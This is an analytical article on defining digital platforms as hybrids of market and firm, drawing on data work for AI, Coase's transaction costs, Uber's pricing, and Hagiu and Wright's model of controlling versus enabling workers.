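# The digital platform as a hybrid of market and firm: software as a service, taskified work and automation in AI supply chains

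## The four-part definition of a digital platform

A digital platform is an organisation that uses software to connect and direct groups of users, such as drivers and passengers, or companies and the people who do tasks for them. One definition proposed by sociologists of digital labour distinguishes platforms from ordinary companies by four features. Under this definition, a platform mixes market and firm, puts people to work through software offered as a service, splits work into small tasks that produce data, and strives for automation. The current wording comes from research on workers who prepare data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, check the systems' output and sometimes do the systems' work by hand.

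A well-known example of this work is ImageNet, a database of photographs for teaching computers to recognise objects, which helped to establish the technique called deep learning in 2012. More than 50,000 people labelled its 14 million images by hand, about 280 images each (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025, *Where does AI come from?*). ImageNet's makers found, managed and paid these people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients posted small tasks and strangers did them for small sums.

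Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in late 2005, and at one point over 500,000 workers had signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), an essay by someone who worked on the site full-time. The site closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Similar work continues elsewhere. In the survey for *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), 385 respondents had worked on UHRS, a Microsoft platform where people do quick tasks that help to improve machine-learning models.

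### Data work and its three functions

Data work is human labour that generates, labels, checks or corrects the data AI systems need. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) sorted data work by the point at which people step in, in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*. They used 908 questionnaires from workers on a French platform, interviews with workers and company managers, and the platforms' advertising.

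They call the earliest stage AI preparation. Some workers generate data, for instance by recording five ways of asking a virtual assistant about the weather. Others annotate existing data, as the ImageNet workers did. Prices rise with the precision a client wants. Around 2020, putting an image into a category cost one or two cents, drawing a box around an object cost less than ten cents, and marking up every pixel cost a few dollars. Workers often do not know what a task is for. One worker who was told to circle the tomatoes in photographs of salads supposed the task must be useful to someone but could not say how.

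AI verification happens after a system is on the market. A transcriber the researchers interviewed spent six months listening to short recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant. She compared what she heard with the software's transcript, corrected the mistakes and tagged any noise that might explain them.

In AI impersonation, people do some or all of what the AI system is supposed to do. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up that sells an automatic email assistant for scheduling meetings, answered every request themselves for eight months before they had an algorithm. They used the time to learn which patterns to program. A travel start-up advertised automated recommendations but sent all the work to people in Madagascar and did no machine learning. The name "Mechanical Turk" refers to the same practice, since the original was an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine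 with a human player hidden inside.

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville began their study expecting to find only preparation. A start-up founder's complaints about competitors and an intern's disappointment with the travel company led them to identify impersonation, and the transcriber's account led them to identify verification. Such accounts can establish that a practice exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is, particularly when companies have reason to hide it. The categories also overlap. A worker who corrects a system's error while the customer waits is both verifying and impersonating, and the corrected answer may later serve as training data.

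### Why firms buy some work and organise the rest

A laboratory that needs photographs labelled can hire people to do it or pay outsiders for the finished labels. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) is the standard account of that choice. In a market, prices direct work, because people move to where their service pays better. Inside a firm, instructions direct it. In Coase's example, a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to. Coase asked why firms exist at all if prices coordinate production as well as economists said.

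His answer was that using the market costs something. A buyer has to find out the going prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. Economists now call these transaction costs. Employment replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits in return for pay. This is especially useful when the buyer cannot yet say exactly what will need doing, which happens more often with labour than with goods.

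Organising transactions inside a firm also has costs, and these limit the firm's size. As a firm takes on more transactions, each additional one tends to become harder to manage, and managers tend to use resources less well. A firm therefore grows until arranging one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or leaving it to another firm. A company that outsources its office cleaning, for example, has in effect judged that paying a contractor costs less than hiring and supervising cleaners, and it may reverse the decision if the contractor raises its price.

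Both of Coase's options look bad for labelling the photographs. Amazon told prospective clients that hiring a large temporary workforce was slow, expensive and hard to scale. Bargaining separately with 50,000 strangers over labels worth a cent or two would cost far more than the labels. Mechanical Turk made the purchase feasible by giving everyone the same procedure for offering, accepting and paying for tasks. Each exchange was still a market transaction between parties with no lasting commitment to each other, but Amazon owned the rules and software it ran on.

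Mixtures of market and firm are older than computers. Coase mentioned Lancashire weavers who rented power and floor space and got their looms and yarn on credit, an arrangement somewhere between running a business and working in someone else's mill. Such a mixture is therefore not enough to make something a digital platform, and the definition also needs the other three criteria.

### The wording of 2025 and the chapter behind it

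Tubaro and colleagues state the definition in a single sentence of their introduction. A digital platform is "a hybrid form" between market and firm that also meets three criteria:

- it runs "a software-as-a-service (SaaS) infrastructure to put users to work";
- it breaks work into small units, "'taskifying' labour processes to generate data";
- it is "striving toward automation".

Software as a service is software that runs on the provider's computers and reaches the user over the internet, usually for a fee. Casilli (2021), in *Waiting for robots*, uses "taskify" to mean breaking a complex process into standard tasks that are easier to coordinate. Tubaro and colleagues credit the whole definition to *The Platformization of Labor and Society* (Casilli and Posada, 2019). After their own fieldwork, Tubaro and colleagues loosened the first part, so that a platform may be a firm, a marketplace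 or anything in between.

The chapter contains no such sentence. It is about "platformization", the spread of platforms as a way of organising economic life, and Casilli and Posada discuss five aspects of it in turn.

Casilli and Posada argue that financial crises shook people's confidence that prices reflect value, while large companies between 1980 and 2000 stopped reinvesting their earnings and instead cut staff and rewarded shareholders. Platforms developed in response to both failures. They match people, goods and services by algorithm instead of waiting for buyers and sellers to settle on a price. Casilli and Posada then qualify this contrast, describing a platform as an organisation "halfway between a market and an enterprise" more than a break with the past. Their example is Amazon, a steeply hierarchical company that also runs a marketplace for other sellers.

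Casilli and Posada next argue that platforms earn money by taking fees, selling subscriptions or giving advertisers access to users' information, and that they profit most from the content and data that users supply. They consider supplying these a form of labour, on a continuum from unpaid social media posts, through tasks that pay a cent or two, to badly paid driving and delivery. To combine so many contributions, a platform must reduce each to a small standard unit, in the extreme case a click. The resulting data train automated systems, and people continue to fill in where the systems fail.

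The historical step is the weakest. Casilli and Posada support it with commentary on the crises and on corporate finance, but they do not test whether anyone turned to platforms for these reasons. Coase's reasoning suggests that software cut the cost of finding, contracting and paying strangers, so exchanges that had been too expensive became worthwhile. That would explain platforms without any loss of confidence. The 2025 wording does not depend on which explanation is right, because Tubaro and colleagues kept the description of the hybrid and left out how it arose.

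| Aspect in Casilli and Posada | Counterpart in Tubaro and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms answer the failings of markets and enterprises | A hybrid of market and firm | Description kept, historical cause dropped |
| Platforms capture users' content and data | The words "to generate data" in the criterion on tasks | Merged; no criterion of its own |
| Platforms put users to work | Users work through a SaaS infrastructure | Kept, with SaaS added |
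| Platforms taskify labour | Labour processes become tasks that generate data | Kept |
| Taskified labour feeds automation | Striving toward automation | Kept, restated as an aim |

In the author manuscript of their 2019 chapter, Casilli and Posada describe a platform as "a software or hardware infrastructure" on which others build applications, services and communities. They never use the phrase "software as a service" (SaaS). The closest they come is a remark, taken from the economist Nick Srnicek's classification of platforms, that cloud companies rent out storage and computing power. The SaaS criterion was therefore added in 2025, and it narrows the definition by specifying how the software reaches its users and on whose machines it runs.

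Merging value capture into the criterion on tasks has larger consequences. In 2019 the question of who profits from users' activity had its own section, and much of that activity was unpaid. One of the chapter's examples is reCAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to tell people from bots. Users' answers also trained the software that transcribed Google Books. The 2025 wording includes the claim that platforms generate data but omits the claim that they keep the gains.

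The list took other forms between the two texts. In his lecture slides *Automation, fauxtomation, and the future of work*, from about 2022, Casilli credits the same chapter with six features, including "multi-sided markets" and "algorithmic matching systems". Neither is among the 2025 criteria. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) cite the chapter for the view that platforms combine traits of firms and multi-sided markets. They treat business process outsourcing companies, which employ staff to do data work for other firms, as a separate category, but Tubaro and colleagues count similar companies in Madagascar and Egypt as platforms. Two of the people who have done most to develop the definition therefore apply it to different sets of companies.

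The word "platform" is also used in two older senses. Engineers use it for a base on which other people build, such as an operating system for which programmers write applications. Casilli and Posada trace the term to computer architecture, and this sense does not imply that the platform's owner organises anyone's labour. Economists use it for a multi-sided market, in which a business brings together distinct groups that each want access to the other, as a payment-card company does with shops and cardholders. Their central question is how the business should divide its charges between the groups.

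### Whether all four criteria must hold

Tubaro and colleagues write that the hybrid form "also meets" three other criteria, which seems to require that a platform meet all four. The 2019 chapter they cite, by Casilli and Posada, is looser. Its conclusion includes among platforms Aadhaar, the Indian state's biometric identity database, and cooperatives owned and run by workers or communities. A taxi drivers' cooperative with its own booking app may not want to automate driving. Under a strict reading of the 2025 sentence, it would not be a platform, though the 2019 chapter treats such cooperatives as one of the promising kinds. The five aspects make better sense as a description of the dominant commercial type, and a given platform may differ from it in one feature or another.

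A strict reading also includes odd cases. Suppose a bank's own call centre runs on rented software, cuts every call into timed steps and uses the recordings to train a chatbot. It fails only the requirement that a platform mix market and firm, so it qualifies under the loosened first criterion, which allows a platform to be simply a firm. Whether that counts against the definition depends on its purpose. The call centre is relevant to someone studying how work contributes to AI, but a regulator deciding which companies to treat as platforms would probably find the definition too broad.

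"Striving toward automation" is the hardest of the four parts to apply, because it can mean either an aim or a result. If it means a result, it would exclude nearly everything in the literature. Facebook launched a virtual assistant called M in 2015, which people were meant to supervise for a limited period. Casilli and Posada report that three years later people still performed up to 70 per cent of the tasks. Writing about the assistants of the late 2010s, they took M as a sign that full automation was not the inevitable outcome its promoters described. The word "striving" fits that view, since an organisation can pursue automation for years without achieving it.

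However, an aim is harder to observe than a result, and companies have commercial reasons to say they aim to automate. Julie Desk's founders and the travel start-up both sold human work as automation. The founders were clearly trying to automate that work, because they studied their own answers in order to program them, while the travel company only claimed to be trying. An outsider could not have seen this difference in the products.

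It is also unclear whose aim should count. ImageNet's makers wanted computers to recognise objects. Amazon, which supplied the workers, advertised Mechanical Turk for training machine-learning models, but also for surveys, content moderation and gathering information from restaurant menus. Of these uses, only the first is clearly automation. A more workable test would be whether someone used the data to build or correct an automated system. The ImageNet labels pass this test, but most surveys that psychologists ran on Mechanical Turk, with the same workers and software, would not.

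## What the platform decides and what it leaves to its users

Whether an organisation mixes market and firm depends on who sets the price of a piece of work, chooses who does it and judges the result. In a market the buyer and seller make these decisions between themselves, and in a firm managers make most of them. The owner of a platform makes some and leaves the rest to users, and platforms differ in which decisions the owner keeps.

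### Six decisions

| Decision | Pure market | Pure firm | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price | Buyer and seller, by bargaining or by posting offers | Management sets both wages and customers' prices | Uber sets fares; clients set the pay on Mechanical Turk; outside sellers set their own prices on Amazon |
| Who is matched with whom | Each side looks for the other | A manager assigns the work | Uber's software offers a trip to a driver; Mechanical Turk workers picked tasks from a list |
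| Who may refuse | Anyone | Employees may refuse only what lies outside their contract | Workers may refuse, sometimes at a cost |
| Who judges quality | The buyer | A supervisor | Customers or clients, whose verdicts the platform stores and uses |
| Who bears idle time | The seller | The firm, which pays for the working day | Usually the worker |
| Who can exclude | Nobody; a buyer can only stop buying | The firm, by dismissal | The platform, by closing an account |

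The market and firm columns describe extremes. Many firms let staff choose their hours, and many markets have brokers who bring buyers and sellers together.

*Click for work* says that on sites such as Mechanical Turk or Uber, workers choose tasks instead of employers choosing workers. This describes Mechanical Turk better than Uber, where software sends a request to a particular driver, who can only accept or decline it. Platforms for online tasks also tend to decide how to split a large job into small tasks before workers choose among them. The review *Understanding the Factors Influencing Self-Managed Enterprises of Crowdworkers* (2024) names freedom over tasks and hours as an important source of satisfaction for workers.

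A platform can let workers refuse jobs but penalise them for doing so. In *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021), Uber told drivers in California that they would see a trip's fare, destination and distance in advance only if they had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. Cancelled trips counted as refusals. Drivers who declined too many trips had to decide on later requests without this information, a penalty that a shopkeeper does not face for turning a customer away.

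Customers on most platforms judge quality, as they would in a market, but the platform keeps their ratings. A ride-hailing company can use them to favour a driver or remove one. In data work, the client that ordered the labels often judges their quality. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a review of research on computing and labour, accordingly counts AI developers as well as platforms among those who can control data workers.

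Uber pays its British drivers for driving to a passenger and for carrying one, but not for waiting. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that working time includes all the time a driver is logged in and available. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that unpaid waiting lets Uber make more cars available to riders without paying for the extra drivers' time. The sociologists Vallas and Schor, whose work *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) reviews, stress how much say platforms give workers over when and how often they work. Unpaid waiting helps to explain this freedom, because a company that paid for waiting would have a strong reason to decide who waits and when, rather than let almost anyone log in.

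Exclusion from a platform is similar to dismissal, except that the person excluded may already be selling elsewhere. Casilli and Posada note that people who sign up to Etsy or eBay do not agree to use that site alone. Sellers whose accounts are closed usually cannot take their customers' ratings with them.

### Uber's fares and Amazon's two roles

Casilli and Posada use Uber's surge pricing to show how a platform can set a price that nobody has bargained over. When riders in an area outnumber the available drivers, software raises the fare there. Casilli and Posada say it multiplies the price of a trip by a number between 1 and 50. According to Uber's *How surge pricing works*, drivers see the affected areas on a map, coloured from light orange to dark red. They then decide whether to go there. Uber says on its current website that the calculation also uses forecasts, and that its staff cap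 the increase in some circumstances, such as major emergencies.

Uber's drivers respond to a price, as people do in Coase's market, but Uber sets that price to influence where they drive. A taxi company with its own fleet could direct its cars by radio instead.

Control of the price affects who gains. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) uses Uber's data to model riders, drivers and the matching between them, and compares surge pricing with a uniform price also set by Uber. Surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15 per cent of gross revenue. On the same measure, riders gained 3.57 per cent, drivers lost 0.98 per cent and Uber's current profits fell by 0.50 per cent. Drivers who worked long hours lost most. Because Uber sets the price in both cases, these figures measure the value of letting fares vary, and do not show whether drivers would do better by setting fares themselves.

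When Uber started in Britain, a fare depended on time and distance, and the company kept 20 and later 25 per cent. Since early 2023 in London, Uber has let the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently from trip to trip. Binns and colleagues examined 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who had used data-protection law to obtain their records. In the year after the change, Uber's median cut rose, and its cut on some trips reached 50 per cent. Drivers earned less per hour in real terms and waited longer between jobs. The drivers were volunteers and the study had no comparison group, so part of the decline may have come from other changes, such as a larger number of drivers.

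Separating the passenger's price from the driver's pay still changes the hybrid. Under a fixed percentage, Uber and the driver both gain from a higher fare, as an agent and a seller do. With two prices, Uber buys a trip from one person and sells it to another, and drivers cannot tell what the passenger paid. Uber introduced a similar system in American cities. A spokesman told The Markup that drivers' fares depended on expected length and duration, demand at the destination and surge pricing, among other things, but he did not say how the software combined them (*Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities*, 2022).

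Amazon keeps market and firm in largely separate parts of its business, so each person deals mostly with one or the other, whereas an Uber driver deals with both in the same trip. Amazon's warehouse staff work under instructions, while independent merchants on its site choose what to sell and at what price, and pay a fee that Casilli and Posada put at up to 20 per cent. Amazon also sells goods itself, in competition with those merchants. *Marketplace Operators Can Induce Competitive Pricing* (2025), which Amazon employees helped to write, describes Walmart and Target as having the same dual role.

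This matters for the first criterion, which Casilli and Posada illustrate with both companies. If any company that employs some people and trades with others counts as a hybrid, the criterion excludes very few businesses. Even a department store that rents counters to perfume brands would meet it. The criterion is stricter if one applies it to a single working relationship and asks who makes each decision within it.

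### Controlling versus enabling

*Controlling versus enabling* (Hagiu and Wright, 2017) gives the most developed economic explanation of why a company keeps some decisions and gives others away. In the paper, "controlling" means employing workers and deciding how they serve customers, while "enabling" means giving independent workers what they need to serve customers as they see fit.

A simple example is the hair salon. Some salons employ stylists, buy the equipment and promote each stylist to customers. Others rent out chairs to stylists who promote themselves, buy most of their own supplies and keep what they earn after a fixed rent. In both, the owner maintains and advertises the salon, and the stylist must make an effort to cut hair well. Coase's choice between making something and buying it doesn't cover the salon that rents chairs, because a firm that buys parts still sells to its own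 customers, whereas this salon lets the stylists deal with customers themselves.

The theory turns on what a contract cannot specify. Hagiu and Wright assume that both sides can observe revenue but cannot write effort or investment into a contract. They can only agree on how to divide the revenue and on a fixed payment from one to the other. A version with one worker has three actions:

Revenue = θe + φE + βa

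The worker always chooses e, the care taken over the job, and the platform always chooses E, such as the quality of its app. Either could choose a, such as spending on the car. The numbers θ, φ and β measure how much a unit of each action adds to revenue. Each action costs half its square, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The worker keeps a share t of revenue and the platform keeps 1 − t.

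A worker who kept all the revenue would raise e until the last unit cost as much as it brought in, at e = θ. A worker who keeps only a share t stops at e = tθ, and the platform, which keeps the rest, stops at E = (1 − t)φ. Whoever controls a also does too little of it, choosing tβ if it is the worker and (1 − t)β if it is the platform. Raising t improves the worker's choices and worsens the platform's.

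Let S = θ² + φ² + β², and let s be the fraction of S that belongs to the actions the worker controls. That is θ²/S if the platform chooses a, and (θ² + β²)/S if the worker does. Adding up revenue and subtracting the costs gives the total surplus for any t. As t rises, the surplus changes at the rate S(s − t), so the best share is t = s. The surplus is then

(S/2)(1 − s + s²)

The platform wants the surplus to be as large as possible because, under the theory's assumptions, it sets the fixed payment so that the worker receives just enough to accept the job. If nobody had to share revenue, the surplus would be S/2, or 2 in the cases below, where β² = 1 and S = 4.

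| Case | Who controls a | Worker's best share | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ² = 1, φ² = 2 | Platform | 1/4 | 1.625 |
| θ² = 1, φ² = 2 | Worker | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| θ² = 2, φ² = 1 | Platform | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| θ² = 2, φ² = 1 | Worker | 3/4 | 1.625 |

The general formulas in Hagiu and Wright's appendix, where t is the platform's share instead of the worker's, give the same figures. Under their rule, the side whose own action matters more to revenue should also control the action that either side could take, regardless of that action's value, β.

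The theory also implies that, in whichever arrangement is better in a given case, the side with control keeps more than half the revenue. Hagiu and Wright cite Upwork and Postmates, where workers kept 80 to 90 per cent, and TaskRabbit, where they kept 70 per cent. Stylists who rented chairs kept all their sales, while employed ones received bonuses of 35 to 60 per cent. These figures broadly fit the theory, but the bonuses range from below half to above it, and a percentage of sales does not show which costs the worker has to pay from it.

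### Why a split needs a further reason

The expression 1 − s + s² is lowest at s = ½ and rises towards either end. If there are several decisions to allocate, each one given to the worker raises s, so the best allocation always gives the worker either all of them or none. Suppose θ² and φ² are both 1.5, and there are two decisions that either side could make, each with a β² of ½. Giving both to the same side, whether worker or platform, yields 1.531, while giving one to each yields 1.5.

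A platform or worker with a small share of revenue invests little in whatever it controls. It is therefore better for one side to hold most of the revenue and make all the decisions that either side could make, so that the small share affects only the actions the other side must take itself. By this reasoning, a platform should leave workers all of these decisions or none, and a lasting mixture needs further explanation.

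One is a difference in costs. Suppose there are two transferable decisions, with every weight set to one as in an example by Hagiu and Wright. If the worker can carry out one decision for half what the platform would spend and the other for twice as much, dividing them by cost yields 1.9, compared with 1.861 if the worker makes both and 1.625 if the platform does. If the worker's cost is instead a fifth lower for one and a quarter higher for the other, dividing them yields 1.596, less than if either the worker or the platform made both. The cost advantages therefore have to be substantial for dividing the decisions to yield the most.

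Price is a special case, because setting it takes no money or effort. A worker who keeps 30 per cent of the revenue and one who keeps 90 per cent would choose the same price, the one that maximises revenue. Since revenue sharing does not distort the choice, the theory gives no reason for whoever chooses the car to set the price too, and whoever has better information should set it. Uber's software tracks demand across a city, and a driver does not. Most of the six decisions in the first table are more like setting a price than buying a car in this respect. A platform that sets fares and assigns trips, while drivers choose and maintain their vehicles, is therefore consistent with Hagiu and Wright's result. They list the choice of car, its upkeep and where to work as the decisions that Uber leaves to drivers.

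Workers' choices can also affect one another, which economists call a spillover. Suppose a is self-promotion, and each unit brings one worker 2 in revenue but takes a total of 1 from the others. The net gain is 1, as before. With the weights of the first case in the table, and the platform's investment counted across all workers, platform control still yields 1.625 per worker, but worker control now yields 1.643. Workers hold back effort because they keep only part of the revenue, and the extra self-promotion they do to win one another's customers makes up for this. Past a certain point, that self-promotion is so wasteful that platform control is better again. Contrary to the usual view, then, a central manager should not always take over when people's choices affect one another.

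A platform with many workers may also do best by employing some and leaving others independent, even when the workers are identical. Its investment in shared things, such as an app or advertising, depends on its average share of revenue. It keeps a larger share of the revenue from employees, so employing some workers makes it invest more, which benefits them all. If the three weights are equal, again counting the platform's investment across all workers, the platform does best by employing half the workers. This yields 1.188 per worker, slightly more than the 1.167 from employing all or none. Hagiu and Wright give franchise chains such as McDonald's as examples, since they own some outlets and license others. Amazon's two roles look similar, although a shop that buys and resells goods is neither controlling nor enabling in their scheme.

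All of these results assume that contracts cannot specify effort, and software weakens that assumption. Hagiu and Wright's slides for an earlier version, *Enabling vs. Controlling* (2015), show that in the one-worker case employment is always the better choice if the contract can specify the worker's effort. The company can then keep all the revenue and pay directly for the effort. An app that records a driver's route, or times every label a data worker draws, brings a company closer to being able to write such a contract.

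The law can create a hybrid too. In January 2020, weeks after California began to enforce a law meant to make many gig workers employees, Uber let drivers at three airports raise their fares in steps of 10 per cent, up to five times the normal rate. The company hoped to strengthen its argument that drivers were independent, according to *Uber tests letting some drivers in California set their own fares* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). That November voters approved Proposition 22, which let companies like Uber treat drivers as contractors. Uber withdrew the feature the following spring. Some drivers felt deceived, according to a critical column, *Uber reneges on the ‘flexibility’ it gave drivers to win their support* (Los Angeles Times, 2021).

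Uber gave a commercial reason, telling drivers that 80 per cent of riders offered a fare above the normal rate had declined it and not asked again, and that cancellations had risen by 117 per cent in a year. If one driver's high price makes riders leave Uber altogether, the other drivers lose as well, and in Hagiu and Wright's theory the platform should set the price when this effect is strong. But during that year Uber had also stopped showing riders an exact price in advance, and the pandemic had disrupted travel, so its figures cannot isolate the effect of the drivers' prices. The timing suggests that Uber had kept this division of decisions only because of the legal threat.

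### Evidence from different kinds of work

Earlier research tended to sort the software that manages workers into two types, one that matches people and leaves them autonomy and one that controls them. In *Algorithmic Management in Limbo*, Robinson, Jarrahi and colleagues (2026) found both types on the same platforms, in proportions that varied with the demands of the task. They analysed interviews with 33 platform workers and documents from 23 platforms, and developed their categories from this material instead of testing a prior hypothesis.

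Their finding supports treating the first criterion as a matter of degree, and it counts against the simple prediction that platforms keep everything or nothing. It does not refute Hagiu and Wright, whose result concerns costly investments, whereas much of what software does when it manages workers is assign and monitor. Interviews with workers cannot establish why an owner chose a particular mixture, and 33 interviews across 23 companies provide little evidence about any one company.

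The task cannot be the whole explanation, because platforms offering the same service divide the decisions differently. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studies a ride-hailing platform on which drivers bid for each trip and riders choose among offers with different prices and waiting times. The platform is Liftago in Prague, which uses licensed taxi drivers, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* Liftago's drivers do much the same work as Uber's in London, but they set their own prices.

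*Pricing Control and Regulation on Online Service Platforms* models a platform that cannot see what a job costs each worker. Workers who set their own prices can take their costs into account, but they may compete too hard or too little. A platform that takes a commission may do better by setting prices itself or by letting workers set them, depending on conditions. With a slightly more complex fee, tied to workers' posted prices or the number of customers they serve, the platform can let workers set prices and do just as well as if it set them itself.

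The best test of deliberately splitting decisions between a platform and its users comes from a website where people rent out their own vehicles. Owners had set their own prices, but most rarely changed them, and many vehicles stood unused. *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces* (Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,218 owners over about two months. The company randomly assigned owners to lose all control of prices, to adjust the company's price up or down by as much as 30 per cent, or to keep setting their own prices.

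| Outcome | Company sets the price | Owner can adjust it by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Owners leaving the site | +30.5 points | About +15 points |
| Share of time the car is available | −18.9 points | −12.2 points |
| Bookings cancelled by the owner | +19.8 points | +12.6 points |
| Revenue of owners who stayed | +53.2% | +51.4% |
| Revenue per hour rented | −26.2% | −12.9% |

The changes are relative to owners who kept full control, 8.9 per cent of whom left. Owners whose prices were set by the company earned more, but their cars were rented out for far longer, and revenue per mile fell by 36.1 per cent. Wear, cleaning and dealing with renters took money or time that the company could not observe. These owners could no longer set the price, so they used the decisions still left to them and withdrew their cars or cancelled. About 42 per cent of owners with partial control used it to raise the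 price, which suggests that costs differed a good deal between owners.

This shows the cost and information argument for a hybrid in practice. The evidence comes from a single site, where the owner supplies a car and little labour, and from a pricing system that lowered prices on average. The large rise in revenue also depended on most other owners still setting their own prices. The company had originally planned to take full control, but it introduced partial control for everyone in that city, and revenue rose 12 to 20 per cent compared with the same weeks a year earlier. Over the next year and a half, owners set prices on average 3 to 6 per cent above those the company proposed.

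## Hybrid, distinct form or ordinary firm: three views of the platform

Economists had a theory of arrangements between market and firm long before app-based work existed, but researchers disagree about whether it covers platforms. Some describe the platform as a mixture of older ways to organise work, others as a distinct form, and a third group as a firm that has moved its workers outside its legal boundary. The dispute affects the four-part definition, which begins by calling the platform a hybrid.

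### Hybrids before platforms

Coase compared two ways to coordinate work, and Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, distinguished three: the market, the hierarchy (coordination by instructions inside a firm) and the hybrid. Long-term contracts and franchises are hybrids. The owner of a franchised restaurant invests capital and keeps the profit after fees, but follows the brand's rules on food and service.

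A supplier's investment shows why companies would choose a hybrid over a market or a single firm. Suppose a carmaker wants a door handle that needs a special mould. Once the supplier has paid for the mould, the carmaker can demand a lower price, because the mould is worth little to anyone else. A supplier who foresees this will not buy the mould. The carmaker could take over the supplier, but then the supplier's managers would gain less from keeping costs down. A ten-year contract with a price formula and an arbitrator protects the investment and preserves much of the incentive to keep costs down. In Williamson's scheme, such a hybrid coordinates better than a market but gives weaker incentives, and it gives stronger incentives than a firm but less cooperation.

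This places every arrangement somewhere on a line between market and firm. Powell (1990), in *Neither Market Nor Hierarchy*, objected that networks do not belong on that line. In a network, independent parties deal with each other repeatedly, share information and return favours. A builder who has called the same electrician for years does not ask for bids on each job and cannot give orders as an employer would. Both count on future work and on their reputations. Powell's examples come from craft and high-technology industries, regional economies, and industries in which large firms had once done everything themselves.

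Powell's objection means that an organisation that is neither a market nor a firm may blend the two or run on some other principle, as networks do with reciprocity. A platform can therefore differ from both markets and firms without being a hybrid.

### The platform as a mixture

Casilli and Posada describe the platform as "halfway between a market and an enterprise", which places it on Williamson's continuum between market and hierarchy. Garcia Calvo, Kenney and Zysman (2023), in *Understanding work in the online platform economy*, find features of markets, hierarchies and networks in the platform, yet call it a new institutional form. Their position is consistent, since a combination of existing features can work in a new way, but listing those features doesn't show whether it does.

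They define an online platform as a virtual place where two or more sides deal with each other, and they count Amazon's sales from its own warehouse as ordinary e-commerce. This makes the first criterion harder to meet than when Casilli and Posada applied it to Amazon as a whole, because the focus is then on the marketplace, where Amazon sets rules for merchants it does not employ.

Garcia Calvo and colleagues also complain that most research covers a few well-known companies, such as Uber and Mechanical Turk. They are certain that people earn more through YouTube, app stores, Airbnb and online marketplaces than through such companies. A potter on Etsy decides what to make, when to work and what to charge, so a theory based on ride-hailing will overstate how much platforms resemble firms.

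The mixture view handles this variety well. On Craigslist, a classified advertising website, buyers and sellers find each other and settle the price themselves, whereas Uber sets the fare and picks the driver. Both fit on a range from market to firm. The view also fits Robinson and colleagues' 2026 finding that control and autonomy coexist on the same platform in varying proportions. But almost any organisation can be placed on such a range, so the view explains little until someone specifies which features come from markets and which from firms.

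In *Hierarchies without Firms?*, the legal scholar Aloisi (2020) compares the platform with older forms of organisation feature by feature and calls it the "Cerberus firm", after the three-headed dog of Greek myth.

| Feature | Market | Hierarchy | Network | Cerberus firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | Contract and property rights | Employment | Complementary strengths | Contract and property rights |
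| Means of communication | Prices | Routines | Relationships | Relationships |
| Settling conflicts | Haggling, then the courts | Orders and supervision | Reciprocity and reputation | Supervision, reciprocity and reputation |
| Flexibility | High | Low | Medium | Low, nominally high |
| Commitment | Low | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to low |
| Tone | Precise or suspicious | Formal, bureaucratic | Open-ended, mutual benefit | Formal, bureaucratic |

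The Cerberus firm in the last column mixes features of market and hierarchy rather than falling halfway between them. It takes its legal basis from the market and its supervision and tone from the hierarchy. An Uber driver, for example, can leave at any time, like a market trader, but the company tracks the car and can close the account. Williamson's hybrids instead compromise on each feature, so a franchise involves more commitment than a market sale and looser supervision than a job.

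Some of the entries are doubtful. An offer on a driver's phone that shows a fare and expires in seconds does not seem relational. Aloisi's entry for flexibility is also disputed. Surveys find that platform workers highly value their freedom to choose their hours, but critics call that freedom largely an illusion.

### Co-opting as a principle of its own

Stark and Pais (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Management in the Platform Economy* that markets contract, hierarchies command, networks collaborate and platforms "co-opt". To co-opt, in their sense, is to use assets and activities that belong to other people without buying them or employing anyone. They reach this account of the platform by rejecting the three older forms in turn.

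They agree with economists that platforms connect several groups, but they do not think this makes a platform a market. Exchanges for digital currencies, which look more like markets than most platforms do, also issue and store money, lend it, sell insurance and settle disputes. A broker takes little more than a fee, but a platform also records what the participants do, owns the data and gives them no share of the income from it. Many platforms also become monopolies. The first two points show that the owner does more than host a market, but not that the market has disappeared. Stock exchanges also write rules, discipline their members and sell data on trades, and people still call them markets.

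Stark and Pais accept that the company at the centre of a platform probably has bosses and departments, but they argue that the platform extends beyond that company. Uber's drivers serve as its workforce and eBay's sellers as its sales force, though neither company employs them. Amazon can watch independent merchants' accounts to find profitable niches and then enter those niches itself. Customers contribute too, for instance when Spotify uses their likes to build playlists. The argument draws on Watkins and Stark's 2018 idea of a "Möbius organizational form", an organisation with no clear inside or outside, named after the twisted strip that has only one side.

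Networks also rely on outsiders, but network partners come to trust each other through repeated dealings. On a platform, users rely on a stranger's ratings instead. A platform's owner also wants long relationships, but secures them by making it hard to leave. Sellers who cannot take their ratings to a rival site stay whether or not they are loyal, and contracts with platforms usually let the owner change the terms with little or no notice.

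Platforms also co-opt customers into management. A passenger who gives a driver three stars wants only to comment on the trip, but once software combines that rating with others, the passenger has done part of a supervisor's job without being given a supervisor's authority. Stark and Pais argue that this lets everyone deny responsibility, because the company can point to the customers, who never made the decision. In early twentieth-century factories that followed Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", rules became fairly stable, and workers could use them to predict their pay and promotion. Platforms, by contrast, keep changing their criteria, and the uncertainty makes people easier to control.

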